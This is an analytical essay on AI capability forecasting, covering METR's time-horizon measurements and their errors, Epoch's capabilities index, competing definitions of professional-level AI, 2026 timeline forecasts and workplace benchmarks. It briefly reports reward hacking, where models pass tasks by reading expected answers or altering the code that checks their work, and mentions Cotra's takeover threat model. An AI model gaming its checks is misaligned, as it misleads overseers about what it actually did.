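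Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended. Models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

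The report's main figures are that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, and that this length is about one human working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) attributes both figures to the news site The Information, so the week is a journalist's rounding and might mean 35 hours or 50.

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR gave in January for the period since 2024. The difference doesn't show that progress slowed during 2026, because the tasks changed again. January's revision had moved the estimate by 20 days with no change in the models.

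### When models outgrow the tasks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that a good model and a very good one both score 100% on a saturated benchmark. Time horizons postpone this problem because METR can add longer tasks to the same scale. But to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually fails, and by February 2026 it was running short of such tasks. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

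That is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from a little under half the estimate to more than five times the estimate. The upper bound depends on tasks that the model fails, and few of those were left. David Rein of METR said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee quotes him in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) and concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact.

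Doubling the number of long tasks in January reduced the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, lowering the top of the interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, one fewer than before, and used estimated times for the other 26. The results for the best models, which every forecast starts from, therefore depend mostly on judgements about how long the tasks would take a person.

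Timing people on such tasks is expensive. METR's engineers earned $50 to $100 an hour, so three attempts at a month-long task would cost up to $50,000 in wages before any bonuses. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost around $100,000 in total, which surprised many academics in 2024, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. At METR's top rate, that would pay for three attempts at each of two month-long tasks.

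Reward hacking, or cheating, is another source of error. Models sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, for instance by finding the expected answer in a file or changing the code that checks their work. Counting such a run as a success credits the model with work it did not do, but counting it as a failure may underrate the model, because it might have done the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored.

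How an evaluator scores cheating matters most for a model with a shallow curve. If the scoring changes the success rate near the midpoint by five percentage points, the time horizon of a model like Opus 4.5 changes by about 40%, as it would with any other error of that size.

### Are the human times good enough?

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's data on how long tasks take humans is too weak to support its chart. METR recruited engineers to attempt the HCAST tasks mainly through its employees' professional networks. The 140 engineers made 563 attempts, and the original chart used 286 successful ones for its 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. Witkin considers this sample far too small and too biased to represent software engineers in general.

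He also objects that METR paid people by the hour, so that slow work earned more. If people worked slowly, the tasks and the models' horizons would both look longer than they are. But METR also paid bonuses, including one for speed. On a task that took four hours on average, someone on $100 an hour got an extra $200 for succeeding and another $400 for being the fastest, while wasting an hour earned them only $100. The speed bonus probably discouraged people who had a chance of winning it from working slowly, but it gave those who knew they were slow no reason to hurry.

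*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published by the blogger ErnestScribbler in late November 2026, measured how much such errors could matter. METR treats the average human time as exact and leaves out failed attempts. ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, the uncertainty from having so few attempts, and the tasks no person completed. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one engineer and another would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

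An error that lengthens all the human times by the same factor moves the whole trend line up without changing its slope. Witkin's criticism of the sample therefore weakens the claim that a model has a five-hour horizon much more than it weakens the claim that horizons double every few months. But if stronger engineers tended to get the harder tasks, the error would grow with task length and the slope would be wrong too. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

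The leaked answers Witkin described could also affect the slope. He traced 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in the original collection. Eleven contained tasks with public solutions, and ten more contained tasks that were public themselves. Models may have seen these during training and memorized them. If newer models have memorized more, part of the trend comes from memorization, though nobody has measured how much.

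### Do the tasks resemble real work?

METR had already conceded much of what critics say about artificial tasks. Kwa and colleagues listed five ways in which theirs differ from real work:

- a program can score every task automatically;
- no other people or AI agents are involved;
- resources are seldom scarce;
- a single mistake seldom ruins the result;
- the surroundings rarely change unless the model changes them.

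They also scored each task of a minute or longer for "messiness", using 16 such features. Witkin stresses that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks METR should have made this its main result. But Kwa and colleagues also found that models had improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner tasks. If so, messiness delays a forecast by a certain number of doublings but doesn't slow the trend. The newest model in that comparison dates from February 2025, so we can't infer much from it about how today's models handle messy work. In its latest report, METR moves towards more open-ended tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed this change in Newsroom America's account.

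Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, go further and reject human time as a measure of difficulty. They praise the tasks as varied and challenging, but object that the time a person needs depends on too many things at once. Counting the words in a longer passage takes a person more time, but it isn't harder in the way that a difficult proof is. They say someone could assemble one reasonable collection of questions on which GPT-4 gets half right with an average human time of 30 seconds, and another with an average of 20 minutes. The four minutes that METR gave GPT-4 would then depend more on the choice of questions than on the model.

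Evidence from later in the series partly supports them. Time Horizon 1.1 changed GPT-4's result considerably by changing the tasks, and METR wrote that the revision had shown how important it is to define which tasks the collection should represent. William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) provides a more direct test. It drops METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, and instead estimates the relationship from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. The estimated curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes three minutes.

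GPT-4's four-minute time horizon falls in the range where longer tasks are not much harder for models, and there Marcus and Davis's objection is strongest. It is much weaker for a forecast that starts from several hours, where longer tasks do tend to be harder for models. However, there is less data on tasks that long, and most of the human completion times for them are guesses.

Fithian's result also means that METR's doubling times since 2023 and 2024 could be too short. Both include progress from 3 minutes to 30, which was much easier than the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A rough check is to measure the trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already past the easier stretch. Time horizons rose from that model's 60 minutes to Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months. So the fast pace does not come only from the easier stretch, although two models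 are weak evidence for a trend.

Marcus and Davis also object to using a chart about software to make predictions about work in general. AI may have improved unusually fast at programming, because developers can generate practice problems with checkable answers more easily there than in most other fields. In their paper, Kwa and colleagues made no claim about other kinds of work. Marcus and Davis mostly criticize METR's blog and social media posts, which left out the paper's qualifications.

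### Extending the trend to a month-long task

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. If GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week means 40 hours at 50% success, it has to grow 4.2-fold, or 2.1 doublings, to reach a month. That would take 7.4 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and 14.4 months if it doubles every seven. METR plots models by release date, so counting starts from Astra's release in September 2026, and the horizon would reach a month in April or November 2027.

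Repeating the calculation at 80% reliability requires Astra's 80% horizon. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR's chart shows an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Mythos Preview, a quarter of its 50% horizon. If the ratio is the same for Astra, its 80% horizon is 10 hours. If the ratio is as low as Opus 4.5's, it is less than 4 hours. The table uses the same two doubling times for 80% as for 50%, since horizons have grown at a similar rate at both levels.

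| Starting point | Success rate | Doublings to 167 hours | At 3.6 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, September 2026 (Astra) | 50% | 2.1 | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| 12 hours, February 2026 (Opus 4.6) | 50% | 3.8 | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 10 hours, September 2026 (Astra, narrow gap) | 80% | 4.1 | November 2027 | January 2029 |
| 3.7 hours, September 2026 (Astra, wide gap) | 80% | 5.5 | April 2028 | November 2029 |

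At the faster pace, the two 50% starting points give nearly the same date, because the horizon grew about that fast between February and September. At the slower pace, starting from Opus 4.6 gives a date five months later than starting from Astra. By September, the horizon was already longer than the roughly 24 hours implied by the seven-month trend.

Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% delays the date by 7 to 24 months, depending on the pace and the gap. The choice of success rate matters as much as the choice of doubling time, yet forecasters who quote a single date often don't say which rate they mean. A 50% horizon of a month would be a moderate improvement on what Astra can do now, since with the narrow gap it would already complete a month-long task about one time in five.

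Errors in the starting point also matter more when a target is only two doublings away than when it is distant. If the horizon is wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the date shifts by more than four months at the faster pace and more than eight at the slower one.

The 167 hours also measure the time of a skilled programmer who is new to the code. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an estimate that an expert in the area may be up to ten times as fast. A project that takes such an expert a month could therefore count as 1,670 hours on METR's scale. That adds 3.3 doublings, which take one year if each doubling takes 3.6 months and almost two years if each takes seven. The 50% dates for a month of the expert's work become April 2028 and October 2029.

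All these dates assume a constant doubling time. They also cover single tasks with clear instructions and checkable results, which is less than most people mean by a month of someone's job.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Calculating a time horizon requires knowing how long people take to do every task. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score that Epoch AI publishes for AI models, is calculated from test results alone, using the statistical method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

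The method works because some models have been tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose old models were tested only on an easy benchmark, new models only on a hard one, and a few models in between on both. Those few models' results show how much harder the second benchmark is, and so how far apart the old and new models are. When one benchmark saturates, a harder one can replace it without breaking the series. The starting point of the scale is arbitrary, so a score of 150 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

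Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined the index and three other measures, and found that several of them clearly sped up at about the time the first models that reason at length before answering appeared in 2024. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

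According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the usual rule for converting ECI scores into time horizons is that the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months. At OpenAI's 16.4 points a year, it doubles every 3.7 months, almost the same as METR's latest figure. This match is weaker confirmation of METR's figure than it looks, because the five-point rule comes from METR's own measurements. The index adds only that scores on many other tests have kept rising at the rate expected from the horizons.

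The conversion can also be used to estimate the horizons of models that METR has not tested, or for which its tasks are too short. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025. A gain of 14 to 16.4 points a year adds up to 15 to 18 points over the 13 months to Astra's release, or 3.0 to 3.6 doublings of the horizon. If the rule also holds for the 50% horizon, the best models have a horizon of 29 to 42 hours. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, did a similar conversion from Anthropic's internal index and got 30 to 40 hours.

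Todd's chart was circulating before METR published its longer tasks, so his estimate was a real prediction, and METR's figure of about a working week agrees with it. People worked out the rule when METR could measure only up to about 16 hours, so the rule has held somewhat beyond that range. But one rounded figure is not enough evidence that it will hold up to 167 hours.

A converted horizon is also less specific than a measured one, because a model that improves only at mathematics or reading images gets a longer converted horizon without getting better at software. Lewis's objection about unequal units applies to the index too.

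## What counts as doing the work of a whole field

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster must first choose the level that counts as professional work, and forecasters who seem to disagree about AI have often chosen different levels. In November 2026 Mother Jones presented three alarmed statements together. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, expected an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Cotra described evidence that, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people. These forecasts concern a process, a level of ability and a catastrophe, so a reader could accept any one of them and reject the other two.

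### Eight milestones

The table lists the milestones that forecasters of professional-level AI use most.

| Milestone | What the AI must do | Does physical work count? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, in OpenAI's definition | Outperform people, with a high degree of autonomy, at most economically valuable work | Unclear |
| Automated coder | Be worth more to coding at the leading AI company than all its human software engineers | No |
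| Superhuman AI researcher | Do AI research so well that a company would choose it alone over the world's best researchers without AI | No |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Equal or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No |
| Powerful AI, as Greenblatt reads it | Automate AI research, remote scientific work and most remote office jobs | No |
| High-level machine intelligence | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
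| Full automation of labour | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
| Self-sufficient AI | Keep running and copying itself after every human has died | Yes |

OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify whether "most" refers to tasks, working hours or wages, or whether manual work counts. The commentator Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 basically met the definition. Cotra disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, partly because the model could not yet run a vending machine profitably. A definition is of little use for forecasting if two well-informed people can disagree about whether a released model already meets it.

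The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as an AI system good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose all its programmers than stop using AI for coding (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The group's earlier milestone, the "superhuman coder" of AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, was stricter. It had to do the job of the best human coder on AI research tasks, but faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies.

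An automated coder can also do much less of AI research and development than an automated researcher can. Wiblin (2026) points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that software engineering is only one part of that work, and that it takes up less of the staff's time as AI does more of it. He thinks important, messy parts of the work could lag behind coding by many years.

Even an exact definition of a milestone does not settle which level on a trend line corresponds to it. In April Kokotajlo (2026) lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This cut 1.6 doublings from the forecast, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he was using, although the milestone had not changed. By August he and his co-authors doubted that any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated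 coder, and preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers instead.

"Powerful AI" comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks with everything a person has at a computer. It also runs as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt turned the description into something that could prove false in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He took it to mean that AI could:

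- carry on AI research and development without people, at least about as fast as human staff would;
- do virtually all the remote work in scientific research at any single company or laboratory, in most relevant fields;
- do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to cover perhaps a quarter or more of such work in the United States.

He would count the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously could not do any of these by the start of July 2027. In late 2025, he estimated about a 6% chance of powerful AI by early 2027.

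*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a large 2023 survey that asked AI researchers when to expect high-level machine intelligence and the full automation of labour. The first question is about tasks and the second is about occupations, but both concern what machines could do, whether or not employers have adopted them. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close. The median forecasts were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation. Different researchers answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile the dates. The 69-year gap shows that wording can move a forecast by decades even when the meaning hardly changes.

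Cotra avoids the term AGI and prefers to forecast self-sufficient AI. She means a population of AI systems, with its chips, factories, power supply and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair the power grid and data centres, mine quartz, make it into wafers and etch the wafers into chips. Eventually they would also have to find substitutes for whatever ran short.

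This milestone, unlike the others in the table, depends on what people have built and handed over to AI. If AI could run power stations but people still ran them all, the AI population might not survive on its own. Cotra considers this dependence an advantage of the milestone. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work within a couple of years of AI being able to do it, and thinks anyone who expects a much longer delay has a real disagreement with her about the future.

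### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined three levels of automation that apply to any sector, from farming to finance. She asks what would happen to the joint output of people and machines if either disappeared.

- At adequacy, machines alone can produce some output, however little.
- At parity, removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people.
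- At supremacy, removing the people would raise output.

She illustrates adequacy with farming. Tractors, seed drills and combine harvesters have raised yields so much that farmers would probably lose well over 90% of their output if they had to work like medieval peasants. But if no human could do any farm work, the machines would stand idle and output would fall by 100%. So farm machinery is not adequate, even though modern farming depends on it almost completely. The two losses can add up to more than 190% because most of the output requires both people and machines. A large gain from machines is therefore not evidence that they could do the work alone.

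Her example of supremacy is chess. A person who teams up with a chess program can avoid losing to another program only by deferring to their own on every move, and so contributes nothing.

Invented figures for an AI company show how the levels relate. The rate of progress with people and AIs together is 100.

| Progress without the AIs | Progress without the people | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
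| 60 | 0 | None |
| 40 | 5 | Adequacy |
| 20 | 30 | Parity |
| 10 | 80 | Cotra's "full automation" |
| 5 | 110 | Supremacy |

At parity in this example, the company would still lose 70% of its progress if it dismissed everyone. Cotra places the full automation of AI R&D somewhat beyond parity. By her test, AI R&D is fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls this threshold "pretty arbitrary", and it allows for people to still make a useful contribution after "full" automation.

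The August definition of an automated coder requires only parity for coding at one company, which is a lower bar than the name suggests. Kokotajlo's median guess is that AI will make programmers 20 times as fast by the time it reaches this milestone. A company that then gave up AI would code at a twentieth of its usual speed. If it cared only about speed, it would rather fire its engineers than give up AI once the AIs alone could code slightly faster than that. An AI could therefore meet the definition and still be far from doing software projects end to end at anything like normal speed.

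Cotra doubts that AI has reached even adequacy in AI research. She expects that if agents replaced everyone at an AI company, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she would not be totally shocked if AI had already reached adequacy, because thousands of agents writing bad code might still advance research a little over several years.

A survey at OpenAI comes fairly close to measuring parity. The company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. In a separate question, the median was 30% of the team's computing power. At parity, they would give up everyone on the team. A team can spare its first few members more easily than the last few, who direct the agents, so the 40% does not mean that OpenAI is 40% of the way to parity. The researchers might also choose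 differently if they really had to make the trade.

### How far the definition moves the date

Cotra claims that someone whose median forecast for powerful AI is only a few years away can easily double or triple that time by changing the definition. Her own guesses for AI research fit this, with adequacy within about two years, parity in about four and supremacy within about five.

Other forecasts made in 2026 show the same effect. In August, Kokotajlo's median was 15 months away for an automated coder and about 28 months away for a superhuman AI researcher. In late July, Metaculus forecasters gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI", 25 months away, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", about 75 months away. The weakly general AI has to hold a convincing conversation, pass a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game.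 The general AI system has to pass a much harder conversation test, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car with robot hands.

The choice between neighbouring milestones matters less the further away they are. A three-year gap between them more than doubles a two-year forecast but lengthens a thirty-year forecast by only a tenth. The choice therefore mattered much less when Cotra's median for transformative AI was 2050 than it does to forecasters who now expect these milestones before 2030.

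The time between two milestones also has to be forecast. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. They think the two could be only months apart because automated researchers would speed up all later progress. Someone who expects little acceleration could agree with them about when the AI researcher will arrive and still expect all office work to be automated years later.

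For this reason, forecasters can't be neatly ranked from earliest to latest. In a comment on *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), one forecaster first said his timelines were between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After checking his numbers, he found that his forecasts were close to Lifland's on both of their main milestones, but earlier for the automated coder and later for top-expert-dominating AI.

*AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a machine-written summary of another 2026 forecast, lists one person's probabilities for the end of 2028: 39% for an automated coder; 30% for parity in AI research; 19% for top-expert-dominating AI; and 17% for parity across the industry that builds and powers AI, and in armed conflict. If the summary is accurate, one person can answer "quite likely" or "unlikely" from the same evidence, depending on the milestone.

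### Current forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a demanding standard. The table lists its results alongside the other forecasts.

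| Forecaster | Milestone | Condition | Median | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Lifland and colleagues | Automated coder | Development as fast as technically feasible | November 2027 | August 2026 |
| Halstead, in the same update | Automated coder | As above | January 2029 | August 2026 |
| Lifland, in the same update | Automated coder | As above | January 2030 | August 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 | November 2026 |
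| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | As above | No single median; 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence | Parity in AI research | None stated | About 2030 | 2026 |
| Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence | Self-sufficient AI | None stated | Before 2036 | January 2026 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | None | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | None | October 2032 | July 2026 |
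| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, demanding definition | Arrives before 2100 | 2047 | April–May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, demanding definition | Arrives before 2100 | 2050 | April–May 2026 |

The August dates for an automated coder are already out of date. If a superhuman researcher is likely in 2027, an automated coder must be at least as likely by then, because a company that would choose AI over the world's best researchers would presumably choose it over its own programmers too. The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. The forecasts from Cotra, the institute and Metaculus predate that estimate.

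Some of the gaps in the table arise largely because the dates refer to different milestones. Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder and Metaculus's date for a general AI system are almost five years apart, but only the Metaculus question requires robot hands, a successful test and a public announcement. Cotra's two dates are several years apart because self-sufficiency requires mines, chip factories and power stations that run without people.

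Matching the definitions can also reveal a disagreement. Cotra's "about 2030" is for a milestone that covers all of AI research, while Lifland's January 2030 is for one that covers only coding. For the same milestone, she would probably have given an earlier date than he did in August.

The three August forecasts for an automated coder use the same definition and condition, but their medians are more than two years apart. The later ends of their ranges differ far more. Kokotajlo saw a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. The forecasters had seen much the same evidence but weighed it differently. By November, after METR's report, all three thought a superhuman researcher was likely in 2027. The blogger Zvi disagrees slightly in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance below 50%, "but not so far under".

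Matching the definitions does not close the largest gap in the table, which is about twenty years. Top-expert-dominating AI has to equal the best experts, while the institute's AGI only has to beat the 90th-percentile professional. "Every" occupation is stricter than "virtually all" tasks, but the few exceptions that "virtually all" allows seem unlikely to account for two decades. The institute's experts gave a median chance of 80% that most of their panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median only if that happens. If we treat these figures as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 80% × 50%, or 40%, so the unconditional median is later than 2050, which widens the gap.

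The forecasts differ partly because the two groups make different assumptions about policy. The AI Futures forecasts leave out a deliberate slowdown, while the institute's experts could allow for one. Zvi, who also expects fast progress, says dates would move later if AI companies or governments limited the pace. But a pause of a few years would close only a small part of a twenty-year gap.

Forecasters also disagree about what AI can do now, and agreeing on a milestone would not settle that. A forecaster who trusts the company figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* more than benchmark results will expect a later date for every milestone in the table that depends on AI research.

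### What makes a milestone useful

A good forecasting milestone is observable, hard for a developer to reach by a shortcut, and important when it arrives, but few milestones meet all three criteria.

The share of code that AI writes is easy to measure, but Greenblatt found no clear relationship between it and useful output. A company can raise the share by letting AI produce more lines. Amodei predicted that the share would reach 90% between June and September 2025 and essentially 100% by about March 2026. In the autumn of 2025, Claude probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, yet the staff reported being only 20% to 40% faster. Wiblin reports that Anthropic has since put the share at 80%, but that figure doesn't measure how close the company is to needing no programmers.

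Metaculus's questions have strict rules, which makes them harder to argue over afterward, but someone has to run the tests. A model could have every ability that "weakly general AI" requires long before anyone sets up the right conversation test. It could also pass all four parts without being able to hold any particular job.

Cotra's levels are closer to what people care about, but they are hard to observe. She expects nobody to notice when AI reaches adequacy in research, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it. Parity and the 25% test depend on what would happen after mass dismissals, which a company is unlikely to try as an experiment. Greenblatt thinks employees could tell fairly easily whether AI had automated their company's research. Outsiders might have to wait if the company kept its best models to itself.

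METR's work at Anthropic shows how hard it is to tell whether AI has crossed a given threshold. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra concluded from their report that AI had probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly by how much. Outsiders can't settle the question because they haven't seen the redacted evidence.

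Intermediate predictions make a distant or hidden milestone easier to check. Greenblatt worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to what people should see before then. On that path, AI would by September 2026 complete most engineering tasks at an AI company that take a decent engineer many months. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at most research tasks of four to eight hours. The comparison is rough because the company and the mix of work are different, but the result is far enough below that path to count against the prediction months before March 2027.

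Whether a milestone matters depends on the purpose of the forecast. Cotra studies whether AI could take over the world, and she chose self-sufficiency because AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves. The milestone helps bring out disagreements about the future, but she warns that it would be dangerous to wait for it as a warning sign, since AI might seize control while it still relied on people for physical work.

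People disagree about how important automating AI research is. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated how likely a more than threefold acceleration would be if AI matched top human researchers on AI R&D tasks by 2027. This kind of question separates the date of a milestone from its consequences, because two people can agree that research parity will arrive in 2030 but disagree about whether it will transform the economy.

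In a given profession, it is easier to observe an AI doing one complete job than replacing everyone in the field. In Cotra's modest example, an AI runs a vending machine business. It has to choose stock, set prices and deal with suppliers, and its performance can be judged by whether the business makes a profit that month. One profitable machine would be little evidence that AI could do the rest of the work in retailing, but a profit would be harder for an AI to fake than a test score.

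## From test scores to professional work

Most trends that forecasters extend come from tasks a computer can score, while the milestones describe work an employer or client would pay for. Two benchmarks published in October 2025 came closer to paid work by taking tasks from people's jobs and having people judge the results. The best AI system on one benchmark did at least as well as the professionals almost half the time, while the best on the other did so on one project in forty.

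### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers office work in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output. It includes about five occupations per sector, chosen for having the highest total wages among those in which at least 60% of tasks are digital. Professionals from these 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

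For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared unlabeled work by an AI and a human expert. The blinding was imperfect because xAI's Grok 4 occasionally included its own name in its work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had matched the experts, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Parity here means only that graders like the model's work as much as the expert's. This is a much weaker condition than Cotra's parity, which concerns the output of a whole sector.

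Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* to test AI agents on work that clients buy. They collected 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, along with the brief and input files for each. The projects include architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept each AI product as the commissioned work. The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720, out of a possible $143,991.

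| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Professionals wrote them from their own work | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, 3D models, video, audio, games |
| Question for the graders | Which product is better? | Would a reasonable client accept this one? |
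| Best score, October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5's score | 39% | 1.7% |

GPT-5 took both tests, so the difference between its two scores must come mainly from the tests. Project length explains only part of it. If success fell with length as steeply as Claude Opus 4.5's does on METR's software tasks, making the GDPval tasks four times as long would lower GPT-5's score from 39% to about 22%, still 13 times its score on the Remote Labor Index. Missing information doesn't explain much either, because both teams checked that the model had what it needed to do the work.

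The kind of product probably matters more. Many freelance projects require the worker to look at or listen to the result and correct it, which the agents of 2025 did badly. Mazeika and colleagues describe an eight-second video made for a client who had asked for eight minutes, and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' products, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for data graphics, where a model can do most of the work in text or with a single generated file.

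The two tests also treat flaws differently. A GDPval grader can prefer a report with a mistake in it if the expert's report is worse overall, but a client will reject a video that is missing most of its length. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, attribute the disagreement partly to each team creating its own tasks. Their own experiment, which gave the model Kimi K2.5 almost 5,000 simulated workplace requests from nine occupations, shows how much the scoring rule matters. The model averaged 4.1 out of 5 for following the right sequence of steps, but made only about 60% of the required software calls correctly, and few attempts scored well on every measure. The exact figures are not very reliable because the same model also wrote the requests and simulated the software.

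A forecaster who had chosen parity on GDPval as the milestone for office work would have had to declare it reached by February 2026, when, as Epoch AI points out, the economic effects of AI were still muted. The Remote Labor Index has the opposite weakness, because a score near zero does not show whether agents are close to passing or far from it. Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare the agents with one another to detect progress below the pass mark, and newer models generally did better.

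### A survey of thousands of written tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, covered far more occupations than either benchmark, but with simpler tasks. They began with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do. GPT-4 selected the 63% of tasks in which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed for an answer. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 responded in at most 700 words.

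People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the responses from 1 to 9 without knowing that an AI had written them. A 7 means a manager would accept the response without edits as minimally sufficient. An 8 means the response is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. Across 60,845 ratings on 6,648 tasks, 60% of responses scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

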